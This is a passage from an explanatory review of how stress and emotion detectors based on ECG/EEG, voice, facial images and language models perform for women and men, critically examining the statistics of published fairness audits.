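| Support vector machine: specificity | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine: accuracy | 58% | 55% |

With data from the watch, the random forest was more accurate for men and the support vector machine was more accurate for women, so the apparent gender bias depends on the choice of model. Always answering "no stress" would have been right for 54% of the women's recordings and 53% of the men's, and three of the four accuracies are within about four percentage points of that baseline.

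Leakage probably raised the fourth figure, 63% for men. Velmovitsky and colleagues randomly put 70% of the recordings into training and 30% into the test, so the same people appear in both and the software can score well by recognising them. Telling nine men apart is easier than telling 24 women apart, so the software could score higher for men even if men's and women's hearts respond in the same way. The team suggests splitting the data by person in future work.

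### Emotions from EEG

Researchers have also tried to make use of sex differences when recognising emotions from brain signals. Sheoran and Valderrama (2025), in *Impact of sex differences on subject-independent EEG-based emotion recognition models*, trained neural networks to work on people whose data was not used in training. The networks included attention layers, which weight some parts of the input more than others. While people watched emotional clips, these layers gave more weight to signals from the left side of the brain for women and from the right side for men. When the researchers adjusted the networks' output using the person's sex, the odds of a correct answer rose.

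Better overall odds don't show whether women or men gained, or whether there was a gap before. The improvement could come from real differences in brain signals or from the labels. If the labels record which clip was playing, and everyone watched the same clips, knowing a person's sex can't by itself help the software guess the label. If the labels are the viewers' own ratings, and women rated more clips as sad, it can. The difference between left and right is also only indirect evidence of brain activity, because attention weights show which signals were useful for the network's predictions.

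### What a stricter test looks like

Uendes and colleagues give a more realistic idea of what heart signals can do. They kept 26 of their 127 participants entirely out of training and tuning. The stressors included a reaction task, mental arithmetic, a puzzle test and the minute before having to sing. The calm periods included sitting, standing, walking, washing dishes and vacuuming.

The better of the two main models detected 80% of stress (sensitivity 0.80) but also flagged about half of everything else (specificity 0.51). During walking and housework, it mistook 58% of the half-minute windows for stress. If one window in ten is stressful in daily life, about 15% of such a detector's alerts would be correct.

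This result looks much worse than the 93% in Hemakom's table, but vacuuming is not the main reason. When Uendes and colleagues compared stress only with sitting still, the AUROC rose just from 0.74 to 0.77. Longer windows, the EEG and tuning on the test data probably account for more of the difference.

The model also performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of stress. After training without the singing task, its AUROC on that task was 0.56, and the interval included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. This limits what results from mental arithmetic can show about gender. A detector could work equally well for women and men doing sums but work better for one gender when they face an audience, where their reactions seem to depend on who is present.

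The article gives no results by sex. The team acknowledges that scaling everyone's data by the same averages could cause more false alarms for people with a fast resting heart rate or low HRV. On average, women have faster heart rates and, on several measures, lower HRV, so one would expect more false alarms among women, but nobody has tested this on these data. The 26 test participants would include only about 15 women, but rotating the test set until every participant has been in it once would give results for all 71 women and 56 men without new recordings.

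### Physiology or chance?

Hemakom and colleagues attribute their results to hormones. Fourteen of the 21 women were in the luteal phase, and the researchers believe they therefore lacked the protection of high oestrogen, were more stressed than the men and were easier to classify. To explain the stacked model's results, the researchers suggest that the men's low and high stress levels were further apart.

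This is possible, and it fits the higher accuracy for women in all 27 ECG comparisons. But the team worked out the cycle phase from the date of each woman's last period and did not measure hormones. *The Verbal Interaction Social Threat Task* also gives oestrogen the opposite role, suggesting that higher oestrogen and progesterone in the luteal phase may explain the stronger cortisol response. The ECG result gives the hormonal explanation little support, because the cortisol studies would have offered a ready explanation if accuracy had been higher for men.

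*ECG and EEG based machine learning models* (Hemakom, Atiwiwat and Israsena, 2024), a follow-up, compared men, mixed groups and women in different menstrual phases. It reports that phase affects how well the classifiers work and that women in the follicular phase were the least stressed. The second claim agrees with the weaker cortisol response in that phase. But a classifier's output is an uncertain measure of how stressed people are, because it also depends on how many people the classifier was trained on. If the groups were as uneven as in 2023, the follicular classifier would have been trained on seven women.

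Research on cortisol shows that small studies can be unreliable even when the effect is large. In the meta-analysis of the Trier test, smaller studies gave more scattered results, and all three outliers among the studies using a job interview were small. Nine groups showed no significant rise in cortisol, and all nine had fewer than 40 people. The paper recommends at least 40 participants to detect the rise. A difference between women and men in how accurately software detects stress is likely to be a much smaller effect, and the studies looking for it had nine or 19 men.

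For now, chance and the choice of method are enough to explain why the direction changes from one detector to the next, though physiology may also contribute. To test the hormonal explanation directly, researchers could record the same women in both phases, confirm the phase with a hormone test and run one fixed detector on both recordings. Each woman would then be compared with herself instead of with a few other women.

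## Detectors that use the voice

Women's and men's resting heart rates differ on average by roughly half a standard deviation, but the pitch of their voices differs by more than two standard deviations. Voice software can therefore confuse gender with stress or emotion much more easily than a watch that measures heart rate can.

### How women's and men's voices differ

At puberty, testosterone enlarges the larynx and lengthens the vocal folds. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives typical lengths of 16 mm for men and 10 mm for women, and typical pitches of 120 and 200 hertz (vibrations per second). Men's vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, is also longer, at 18 cm compared with 15. The tract amplifies certain frequencies, called formants, which largely determine timbre. Men's formants are lower and closer together. Pitch and formants account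 for nearly all the difference listeners perceive between men's and women's voices.

According to *The Perception of Operational Sex Ratios by Voice*, women's pitch varies more than men's and covers a wider range. Part of this difference may come from measuring pitch in hertz. If a woman speaking at 200 hertz and a man speaking at 120 both raise their pitch by 10%, hers rises by 20 hertz and his by 12. Software that measures pitch in hertz instead of musical intervals will therefore make women seem livelier.

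The measured pitch gap between women and men also depends on how their voices are recorded. In *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, women averaged 189 hertz and men 123 when they recorded themselves reading, but 171 and 133 in phone interviews. If pitch follows a bell curve in each group, a random woman has a higher voice than a random man 95% of the time in the readings and 75% on the phone. The phone figures probably contain measurement errors, since both of the formants (vocal tract resonances) listed were lower for women than for men, while women's usually shorter vocal tracts should make them higher. Non-binary speakers averaged 157 hertz in the readings, with almost twice the spread of either other group.

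### A calm woman and a stressed man

If stress raises everyone's pitch by about 16 hertz, a crude detector that reports stress above 165 hertz would flag about 80% of calm women and 17% of stressed men, given the averages and spreads from the readings. A personal baseline would solve most of this problem, but a hotline often has no earlier recording of the caller.

Real detectors use many features at once, and a model trained on enough women and men can learn what a raised voice sounds like in each, so a difference in pitch doesn't have to cause a gender gap in performance. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) looked for such a link in speech-to-text software. Pitch, loudness and speaking rate differed between women and men in most of the datasets, but these differences seldom correlated with the gaps in performance.

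### What stress does to women's and men's voices

Pitch usually rises under stress. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, a systematic review, found a significant rise in 15 of 19 studies. De Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker*, pooled ten experiments and estimated the rise at 0.55 standard deviations. Correcting for unpublished studies lowered the estimate to 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero.

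The paper's results don't show that the effect is stronger in women, although its abstract describes it that way. Pitch rose by 0.71 standard deviations in the women-only groups and 0.68 in the men-only groups. Only the women's result is significant, because there were 230 women and 39 men. The difference between the two estimates is 0.04, with an interval from about −0.8 to +0.9, so the effect could still be much larger in either women or men.

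In groups that mixed women and men, pitch rose by only 0.14 standard deviations. This is partly because mixing high and low voices widens the overall spread, so the same rise in hertz amounts to fewer standard deviations, perhaps by a third. All the mixed groups also read a set text, while most of the women-only groups spoke freely, and pitch rose much more in free speech. A detector tested on people reading aloud may perform quite differently in conversation.

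Menne, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *Voice as objective biomarker of stress*, tried to detect stress directly. They had 82 people read 20 short sentences before and after holding a hand in water. For 43 of them, the water was ice-cold, a researcher watched, and they believed a camera was filming them. Pitch was an unreliable sign of stress because it varied with sex and from person to person. Two measures of how the voice's energy is spread across frequencies changed with stress regardless of sex. But even after the team removed average sex differences from the features, the best classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.55 at identifying who had held a hand in the cold water, barely better than guessing. The article doesn't give separate results for women and men, and a gap would mean little in a detector this weak.

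Almost all the evidence on gender gaps in voice software concerns emotion. It can't be assumed to apply to stress detectors, because stress and unpleasant emotion may affect the voice differently. In *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, pitch rose by 0.52 standard deviations during stressful arithmetic, but by a non-significant 0.15 when other players left participants out of a ball game.

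### From two actors to thousands of podcast clips

Early emotion detectors used features that engineers chose by hand, and researchers tested them on small collections of acted speech. Some detectors were more accurate for men and others for women. *Employing both Gender and Emotion Cues to Enhance Speaker Identification Performance* (2017) cites early work by Ververidis and Kotropoulos that reached 61.1% accuracy for men and 57.1% for women. *Emotional State Categorization from Speech* (2010) found slightly higher accuracy for women on acted Serbian speech. Human listeners also did better on the women's recordings, so the actresses may have expressed the emotions more clearly.

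Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues cite a Spanish result of 90.9% for female speech and 89.4% for male speech. The dataset had only two actors, one woman and one man, so the comparison can't show whether results differ between women and men in general.

Most recent detectors start from a pretrained model. Developers take a large amount of unlabelled speech, hide parts of each recording and train a neural network to predict them from the rest. The trained network converts each moment of speech into a list of numbers, called a representation. Developers then use labelled clips to train a much smaller network to map the representation to emotions. Both the unlabelled speech and the labelled clips could introduce a gender bias.

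On MSP-Podcast, a large collection of English podcast clips, some of these newer systems did worse for women. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues cite a test in which software's arousal ratings agreed less with human ratings for women than for men, by 0.234 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports 50.4% for men and 45.8% for women on a variant of average sensitivity. On the team's private test set, the figures were 44.8% for men and 28.6% for women. The team considers it a likely cause that its training data contained more men. But Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, say earlier studies often found an advantage for female speakers.

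### Ninety-six models on six datasets

The broadest comparison comes from Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*. They combined 15 pretrained models with six datasets and added a baseline without pretraining, which gave 96 detectors. For each emotion, they calculated the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed cases)

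The table shows women's F1 minus men's in percentage points, averaged over models, for the four emotions that all six datasets include. Positive numbers mean the detectors did better for women.

| Dataset | Speech | Anger | Sadness | Neutral | Happiness | Average of all emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast | Natural, Mandarin | +0.7 | +5.9 | −25.4 | +29.2 | +1.7 |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural, English | +8.0 | −2.7 | −3.4 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
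| BIIC-NNIME | Acted, Mandarin | −6.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| CREMA-D | Acted, English | +0.9 | +8.3 | −2.9 | +9.1 | +2.5 |
| IEMOCAP | Acted, English | +4.8 | +2.8 | −4.5 | +7.0 | +1.7 |
| MSP-Improv | Acted, English | +0.6 | +9.3 | −6.1 | +1.6 | +1.3 |

Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that performance is slightly better for women overall. The averages in the last column are small enough to be noise, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. CREMA-D, for example, has 91 actors, and if scores varied by 10 points from actor to actor, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the women and the men.

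The gaps for single emotions are much larger and cancel out in the average. In BIIC-Podcast, the detectors were 29 points better at recognizing happiness in women than in men, and 25 points better at recognizing neutral speech in men than in women. All nine models in the paper's detailed table show nearly the same two gaps, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the cause, though all nine learned from the same clips and labels.

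F1 may explain part of these gaps, because it depends on how common an emotion is. Suppose a detector catches 70% of happy clips and wrongly flags 20% of the others, for both genders. If 40% of the women's clips and 20% of the men's are happy, its F1 is 0.70 for women and 0.56 for men, a gap of 14 points despite identical error rates. If the women in BIIC-Podcast sounded happy more often and the men neutral more often, both large gaps would appear in the direction the table shows. The paper doesn't list the share of each emotion by gender, so readers can't check this.

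### Happy women and angry men in Mandarin

To compare pleasant and unpleasant emotions, Lin, Wu and colleagues added up the gaps for the pleasant ones and subtracted the gaps for the unpleasant ones. A high total means detectors do relatively better on women's pleasant emotions and men's unpleasant ones. All 16 totals were positive in both Mandarin datasets, ranging from 5 to 44 points. In the English datasets, some were positive and others negative.

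This result arises differently in the two Mandarin datasets. In BIIC-NNIME, the detectors did better for women on joy and excitement, and better for men on anger, frustration and disappointment. In BIIC-Podcast, almost the whole effect comes from happiness. Among the negative emotions in that dataset, the detectors did clearly better for men only on contempt, and they did better for women on sadness by 6 points.

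It is too early to blame the Mandarin language or Chinese culture, because there are only two such datasets and both come from researchers at the same Taiwanese university, so they may share recording or labelling habits. Adding across emotion categories also inflates the totals for datasets with many categories, such as BIIC-NNIME, which has eleven. Still, a product whose detector recognises happiness well in women but anger poorly could portray angry women as content.

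### Training data or pretrained model?

To find the source of the gaps, Lin, Wu and colleagues then measured, for each dataset, the correlation between how much more common an emotion was among women's clips and how much better the detectors recognised it in women. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 in the four acted datasets, where most were above 0.6, and from 0.22 to 0.62 in the two podcast datasets. They conclude that the mix of emotions in the training data strongly affects gender bias.

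This is plausible, since a classifier can gain accuracy by guessing from gender whenever an emotion is more common in one group, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation has only one data point per emotion, which gives four points for MSP-Improv. With the eight emotions of the podcast datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant, and none does. F1 would also produce some correlation by itself, because it tends to be higher for emotions that are more common in the test clips, and the gender differences there are usually similar to those in the training clips. For the cross-validated datasets, the researchers calculated the shares from all the clips, including those used for testing. Repeating the analysis with sensitivity and false positive rates would show how much of the effect remains.

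The pretrained representation seems to matter less. All 15 pretrained models associated women's voices more than men's with pleasant-sounding speech, often strongly. But models with a stronger association did not consistently produce detectors with a larger gap between positive and negative emotions. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, depending on the dataset and the test recordings.

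The gap also depended less on the pretrained model than on the dataset. The average size of the gap per emotion ranged from 4.9 to 6.3 points across pretrained models, while across datasets it ranged from about 3 points on IEMOCAP to about 10 on BIIC-Podcast. The baseline without pretraining had the smallest gap, 2.7 points, which Lin, Wu and colleagues attribute to its poor accuracy. A developer who wants to reduce a gap should therefore look at the labelled clips before replacing the pretrained model.

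### Does fairness survive a change of dataset?

If gaps depend so much on the dataset, a detector that is fair on one dataset may not be fair on another. Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, tested this by transferring detectors from MSP-Podcast, which is in English, to BIIC-Podcast, which is in Mandarin. Both datasets contain natural speech, and the researchers chose nearly equal numbers of clips from women and men. Each detector gave a yes or no answer for one of four emotions.

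In Mandarin, whether detection was more accurate for men or women depended on the transfer method. For anger, two of the three methods had a balanced accuracy of about 58% for men and 70 to 72% for women. The third had 64% for men and 48% for women, which is worse than guessing.

The team then added a standard correction to the best transfer method, giving some training clips more weight to even out the English data. Averaged over the four emotions, the equalised odds gap fell from 0.35 to 0.21 in English but only from 0.52 to 0.44 in Mandarin. A company that checked only the English results would have missed the Mandarin gap, which was about twice as large.

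The share of clips flagged in Mandarin also differed between women and men by 32 to 41 percentage points. Balanced accuracy differed by only 8 to 11 points, so the large differences in error rates and flag rates suggest that the detectors' scores were shifted for one gender. The software flagged an emotion far more often in that group, whether or not the speaker was expressing it. New thresholds for Mandarin might have removed much of the difference.

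Upadhyay and colleagues instead trained a detector on both languages. During training, an extra network learns to predict the speaker's gender from the detector's internal features, and the detector learns features that make gender harder to predict. Training also makes these features similar for English and Mandarin speakers of the same gender. With this method, the average gap in Mandarin was 0.24, and accuracy fell by one to three points. The method needs gender labels for the Mandarin clips only during training.

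The paper's figures don't show which gender the detector would disadvantage, because its two tables of results for the reweighting method conflict. For anger in Mandarin, balanced accuracy is 8 points higher for women in one table and 8 points higher for men in the other. The direction also flips for neutral speech and sadness, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its finding that fairness can fail to transfer is still credible, because both tables show large gaps.

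### Speech language models

Some newer systems replace the emotion classifier with a speech language model, a large language model that accepts audio. A user can play it a clip and ask in plain words which emotion the speaker expresses. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on acted television dialogue in English, with matching speech in Japanese and German. The test set had 1,527 clips of women and 1,473 of men, each labelled with one of seven emotions.

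For every model, the team calculated the gaps between women and men in sensitivity, false positive rate, accuracy and weighted F1, which gives more weight to common emotions. The average gap below is the mean of these four gaps, in percentage points. The last row shows a version of Qwen2-Audio that the team trained further.

| Model | Accuracy, speech only | Sensitivity gap | Accuracy gap | Average gap, speech only | Average gap with transcript |
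|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.3% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 44.5% | 9.3 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| gpt4o-mini-audio | 44.6% | 9.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 40.0% | 9.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Ultravox-0.4 | 25.3% | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| ERM-MinMaxGAP | 54.3% | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The paper reports all the gaps as absolute values, so readers can't tell whether any model did worse for women or for men. Ultravox had the smallest gap on speech alone and was also the least accurate. Adding a written transcript narrowed the average gap for three of the five existing models and widened it for the other two. The gaps also varied by language. For gpt4o-mini-audio, the average was 6.0 points in English, 3.7 in German and 2.6 in Japanese.

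Many of these differences could be noise. Even if every clip were independent, a model that was equally accurate for both genders could by chance show an accuracy gap of up to about 3.5 points in the full test set and 6 in a single language. Four of the five existing models exceed the 3.5-point limit, all by less than two points, and only two of their 15 single-language gaps exceed the 6-point limit. The real limits are higher because clips from one television series share a small cast and so aren't independent.

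Chance could explain some or all of the sensitivity gaps of 9 to 10 points, even though they look more worrying. They are averages over seven emotions, some of them presumably rare. For an emotion with 40 clips from each gender, a model with a true sensitivity of 40% for both would still show a gap of about 9 points on average. Without the counts for each emotion, nobody can tell how much of the measured gap is real.

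### What the fairness training changed

Pang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on clips from the same collection and added a penalty for unequal errors:

total loss = average loss + λ × (largest gap)²

The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct emotion. The "largest gap" is the difference between the average loss for women and for men in the language where that difference is biggest. The weight λ starts at zero and increases while the gap on a separate set of clips is above a target, so the model learns the task before the penalty becomes strong.

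The trained model is much more accurate than the original. Its average gap is also smaller, by about one point, but ordinary training without the penalty accounts for much of that:

| Version of Qwen2-Audio | Accuracy, speech only | Average gap, speech only | Average gap with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.3% | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary training | 46.1% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Training with the penalty | 54.3% | 4.3 | 3.5 |

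The penalty reduced the average gap by a further 0.6 points with speech alone and slightly increased it with transcripts. It cut the sensitivity gap from 11.3 to 6.4 points but raised the accuracy gap from 3.1 to 4.4. In German with speech alone, the accuracy gap grew from 3.3 points in the original model to 9.2. Accuracy improved substantially, but the gain in fairness is unproven. Pang and colleagues used a single random seed, and another training run could easily move the average gap by half a point.

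### What is consistent across studies

Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey of more than 400 studies on fairness in speech technology supports the findings that gaps for single categories can cancel out in an average and that bias in a pretrained representation does not necessarily reach the final detector. The survey shares three authors with *Emo-bias* and relies on that paper for the second finding, so its support is not independent.

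The most consistent gender difference is in detecting happiness. Detectors had a higher F1 for women's happiness than for men's in all six *Emo-bias* datasets, acted and natural, though the difference was under two points in three of them. *CO-VADA* (2025) also reports its largest sensitivity gap for happiness, but not which gender had the higher sensitivity. There is no comparable pattern for anger or sadness, and whether detectors perform better overall for women or men depends on the dataset and the measure.

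Acted and natural speech have different weaknesses as evidence. Actors can all say the same sentences, as in CREMA-D, which rules out the words as the cause of a gender gap but not the quality of the acting. In natural recordings, women and men may talk about different things in different settings. The survey cites broadcast collections in which women appear more often in formal, scripted speech and men in spontaneous conversation. A model trained on them could learn to associate a relaxed speaking style with men.

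In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, one model rated arousal in parliamentary speeches too low, by 0.061 for men and 0.030 for women on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference of about 0.03 is highly significant but would hardly change the impression of one speech. It could still distort a comparison of average arousal between thousands of women's and men's speeches. Another model in the study erred in the opposite direction, making men seem more aroused.

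Tests on studio recordings may also miss a gender gap that appears in use. The survey cites evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. A hotline that plans to screen callers for distress should therefore test its detector on recordings from its own phone lines, with enough callers of each gender, before relying on results from podcasts or actors.

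## Detectors that use the face and video

A face, like a voice, shows both gender and emotion, so face software can also confuse the two. Most audits of this software use photographs labeled by emotion, and they rarely cover stress. Video of a face also contains a pulse signal.

### From a picture to the name of an emotion

The software first has to find the face. Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, started with a common face detector that looks for typical patterns of edges. It failed on people with dark skin, even after the researchers equalized the contrast, so they switched to a neural network. Testers can easily overlook such failures if they calculate accuracy only from the faces the software found. A test that compares results by gender should also count the women and men whose faces the software missed.

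After cropping and aligning the face, the software extracts features. It can measure muscle movements such as "lips apart" or "outer brow raiser", known as action units in a standard coding scheme. Many older programs instead described the image's texture, for example by comparing each pixel's brightness with its neighbours'. Most newer ones apply deep learning to the pixels. A classifier then reports the most likely emotion, usually from a list of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, often with "neutral" added. Networks for video also track how the expression changes from frame to frame.

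Gender can affect several of these steps. A beard hides part of the mouth and chin, and make-up changes the contrast around the lips and brows. A network that learns from pixels can associate beards with anger if many of the angry faces in its training photographs have beards.

### More smiling women and more angry men

Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, found that women were labelled as happy or smiling more often than men in two large collections of photographs from the web. In the test part of RAF-DB, 44% of the women's photographs and 34% of the men's were labelled "happy", while 3% of the women's and 9% of the men's were labelled "angry". In CelebA, 56% of the women and 40% of the men were labelled as smiling.

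In counts of RAF-DB by Xu and colleagues, women's photographs have the label "happy" 1.29 times as often as men's. When Chen and Joo compared RAF-DB faces with the same two muscle movements, women were 1.12 times as likely as men to have that label. Biased labels therefore probably explain only part of the difference. Women may also smile more for the camera, or the people who choose pictures for websites may prefer smiling women.

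A network trained on these pictures can become more accurate by guessing "happy" more often for women and "angry" more often for men when a face is ambiguous.

### Early audits

Xu and colleagues trained a standard image network on each collection, with and without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as rotated or mirrored ones. They averaged the accuracy over the categories, so that rare emotions counted as much as common ones:

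| Test | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, seven categories | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| RAF-DB, with augmentation | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CelebA, with augmentation | 93.6% | 91.2% |

The gender gap on RAF-DB changed direction with augmentation, but neither gap is evidence of bias, because chance alone could produce a gap of about five points. Rare emotions make the averages unstable. For example, only 36 of the women's test photographs and 43 of the men's show fear. The gap was even larger on the 204 test photographs of African-American people. Without augmentation, accuracy was 15 points higher for the men, and with it, accuracy was 21 points higher for the women.

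The CelebA gap is small but more likely to be real, because the test includes almost 20,000 photographs. The usual margin of error for a test that size is under one percentage point, although it should be wider here because CelebA has about 20 pictures of each person. With augmentation, the network was wrong for 8.8% of men and 6.4% of women, so its error rate was about 1.4 times as high for men.

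Domnich and Anbarjafari trained six neural networks on a University of Tartu dataset of 600 video clips, in which 50 people each display six emotions, once sincerely and once pretending. They concluded that some of the networks were biased and others were not, and that the more biased ones had larger gaps between men and women in accuracy and in both error rates. Because the clips come from only 50 people, a few people with unusual expressions could influence the results of all six networks.

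### Seven newer models

In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) tested more recent models on a larger scale. They combined four collections of web photographs (AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB) and trained seven networks on them. Five were general image models and two, POSTER and CEPrompt, were designed for facial expressions.

The table shows how often each label occurs among women and men, and the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in sensitivity between them in percentage points. The last column estimates how large a gap chance could produce, assuming that the 22,858 test photographs are independent and have the same mix of labels and genders as the whole collection.

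| Emotion | Share of women's photographs | Share of men's photographs | Average gap | Range across the seven models | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 53% | 35% | 9.7 | 6.8 to 11.9 | about 1 |
| Anger | 4% | 11% | 10.2 | 4.6 to 15.4 | about 6 |
| Disgust | 2% | 3% | 6.4 | 2.2 to 9.0 | about 9 |
| Surprise | 6% | 6% | 6.4 | 4.4 to 8.9 | about 5 |
| Fear | 3% | 3% | 5.3 | 1.1 to 10.2 | about 8 |
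| Sadness | 9% | 11% | 2.7 | 0.4 to 7.1 | about 4 |
| Neutral | 23% | 31% | 2.6 | 1.2 to 5.3 | about 2 |

The gap for happiness is far above the chance limit in all seven models, and the gap for anger is above it in six. Most of the gaps for disgust and fear could be noise. All seven models were tested on the same photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate tests would be.

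Hosseini and colleagues report only absolute values, so their tables don't show whether any emotion was harder to detect in women or in men. Given the training photographs, the models probably recognised happiness better in women and anger better in men. The classifier that Chen and Joo trained on ExpW showed a difference in the same direction for happiness, and voice detectors also tended to recognise happiness better in women. But the direction is still a guess, and there is hardly any basis for guessing about the other emotions.

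The gender labels are another weakness. Hosseini and colleagues had no self-reported genders, so they used software called DeepFace to estimate gender from each picture. It classified more people as men than as women in all four collections, including RAF-DB. But according to human annotators, 56% of the test photographs in RAF-DB show women. Xu and colleagues left out pictures of uncertain gender, but too few to explain the discrepancy, so DeepFace must have classified many women as men.

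These mistakes could distort the gaps. If DeepFace recognises a smiling woman with make-up more reliably than a frowning woman without it, the group it labels as women will contain too many smiling faces. This can't fully explain the difference in emotion labels, because RAF-DB also has more happy women and more angry men, and its gender labels come from humans. But the published tables don't show how much of the gap in sensitivity would remain with correct gender labels.

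Hosseini and colleagues also rank the models, and conclude that ViT and CLIP, two transformer models, are the most biased and the older ResNet is the least. Their score takes the largest gap among the seven emotions for each of four fairness measures, then averages over the measures and over age, gender and race. This favors models that by chance had small gaps on rare emotions. But the plain average of the gender gaps in sensitivity gives a similar order, with 4.3 points for ResNet, 7.3 for ViT and 7.5 for CLIP. POSTER was the most accurate model overall, at 62%, but its average gap of 6.7 points was larger than ResNet's.

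### A language model that looks at the photograph

In an earlier version of their paper, Hosseini and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. They showed it each test photograph without training it on the four collections, and asked it to name the person's expression in one word from the same list of seven.

Its gender gap in sensitivity was 17.9 points for anger, 14.9 for disgust and 13.6 for fear, each larger than any of the seven trained models' gaps for the same emotion. Its gap for happiness was 6.9 points, near the bottom of the trained models' range.

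This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o-mini is more biased. A network trained on the collections can learn the annotators' habits, including any tendency to see anger in men. A model without this training may judge women and men by the same standard and still disagree with the labels more often for one gender. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing the model's answers for women and men who make the same muscle movements, as Chen and Joo did with human labels. It would be worth running this test on current models, since GPT-4o-mini is far behind them.

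### Changing only the gender

Photographs of women and men differ in many ways besides gender, but a written description can stay the same except for the few words that give the person's gender. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologists Condry and Condry similarly varied only what observers were told about an infant's gender. The observers saw identical reactions and tended to call them anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

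Herbert, Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on six language models in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 captions that an image model had written for photographs of people in everyday situations. From each caption they made a version about a man, a version about a woman and a neutral one about "this person". The language models then chose, from a list of 26 emotions, the ones the person probably felt.

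For each model and emotion, the researchers tested whether the frequency differed between the versions about women and those about men. Four differences were significant:

- GPT-4o-mini differed on doubt or confusion.
- Mistral differed on pleasure.
- LLaMA differed on anticipation and on sensitivity.

GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant differences. Herbert and colleagues conclude that some of the models are biased for at least one emotion, but only four of their 155 tests were significant. At the usual 5% level, about eight would be significant by chance even if no model had any bias, so these four results are no evidence of bias.

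It is also weak evidence of fairness, because the test ignored that the captions come in pairs. Suppose a model names sadness for 200 of the 1,000 women and 170 of the 1,000 men. Comparing these as two separate groups gives a P value of about 0.09, which is not significant. Now suppose the model answered "sadness" for both versions of 165 captions, only the woman's version of 35, and only the man's version of 5. If gender made no difference, the 40 captions where the answer changed should split about evenly, and a split of 35 to 5 would almost never happen by chance. The researchers could apply this paired test to the answers they already have.

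The team also tried to make Mistral less sensitive to gender. Adding an example in which a woman and a man had the same emotions made the differences worse, with five of the 26 emotions then differing significantly by gender. Further training on captions with the gender changed but the emotions kept the same removed all significant differences. However, the retrained model named about 21 of the 26 emotions for every caption, up from three, and never named anger. It treats women and men alike because, like the program that always reports stress, it hardly distinguishes between people.

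Changing the gender in a caption also can't reveal bias that the image model introduced when it wrote the caption. If the image model describes a woman as "smiling" and a man with the same face as "looking at the camera", the language model receives different evidence before anyone changes the gender.

### Does a face show what a person feels?

All of these audits count an answer as correct if it matches the label. But a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, cited by Herbert and colleagues, argued that facial movements alone do not reliably indicate what a person feels in daily life. Someone may frown in concentration or smile at a customer they dislike. If so, a detector can name every expression correctly and still be wrong about the person's emotion.

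Herbert and colleagues agree that software can't reliably infer a person's true emotion, and they describe the task as recognising "apparent emotion", meaning the emotion that annotators see. This narrower claim answers the objection, but it changes what equal accuracy means. A detector of apparent emotion is equally accurate for women and men if it agrees with annotators equally often for both. If annotators call the same smile happy more often on a woman's face, the detector must do the same to get a perfect score.

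A company that claims to detect feelings has to show more than agreement with observers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recognises every smile and reports "happy" each time. If 80 of 100 smiling men feel happy but only 60 of 100 smiling women do, and the rest are being polite, the software will be wrong about happiness twice as often for women, even though it detects smiles equally well in both groups. Any difference in how often women and men smile out of politeness would have this kind of effect, and an audit using photographs labelled by observers would miss it.

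Half of the 600 clips in the Tartu video dataset show a faked emotion. A network that correctly named the expression in every clip would score 100%, although the people felt that emotion in at most half of them.

A test of software that is supposed to notice distress should therefore use people's own reports, not observers' labels.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft has committed to retiring the emotion and gender classifiers in its Face API, a service that lets other companies' software analyse faces. In *PHANTOMATRIX*, Schwerk and Grasnick mention the decision in connection with stereotyping and with emotion software that performs differently for women and men.

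Microsoft's service had already drawn criticism over race. Xu and colleagues cite Rhue's study of 400 photographs of NBA players, in which Microsoft's software and a competitor's gave African-American players more negative emotion scores on average, regardless of how much they smiled. All the players were men, so the study can't show a gender gap.

Retiring a dedicated emotion classifier makes it harder to build an emotion recognition product by accident, but developers can still use general-purpose models for the same task. Hosseini and colleagues got GPT-4o-mini to name expressions with only a short instruction. An audit of a company's emotion software should therefore also cover any general-purpose models its developers may have used this way.

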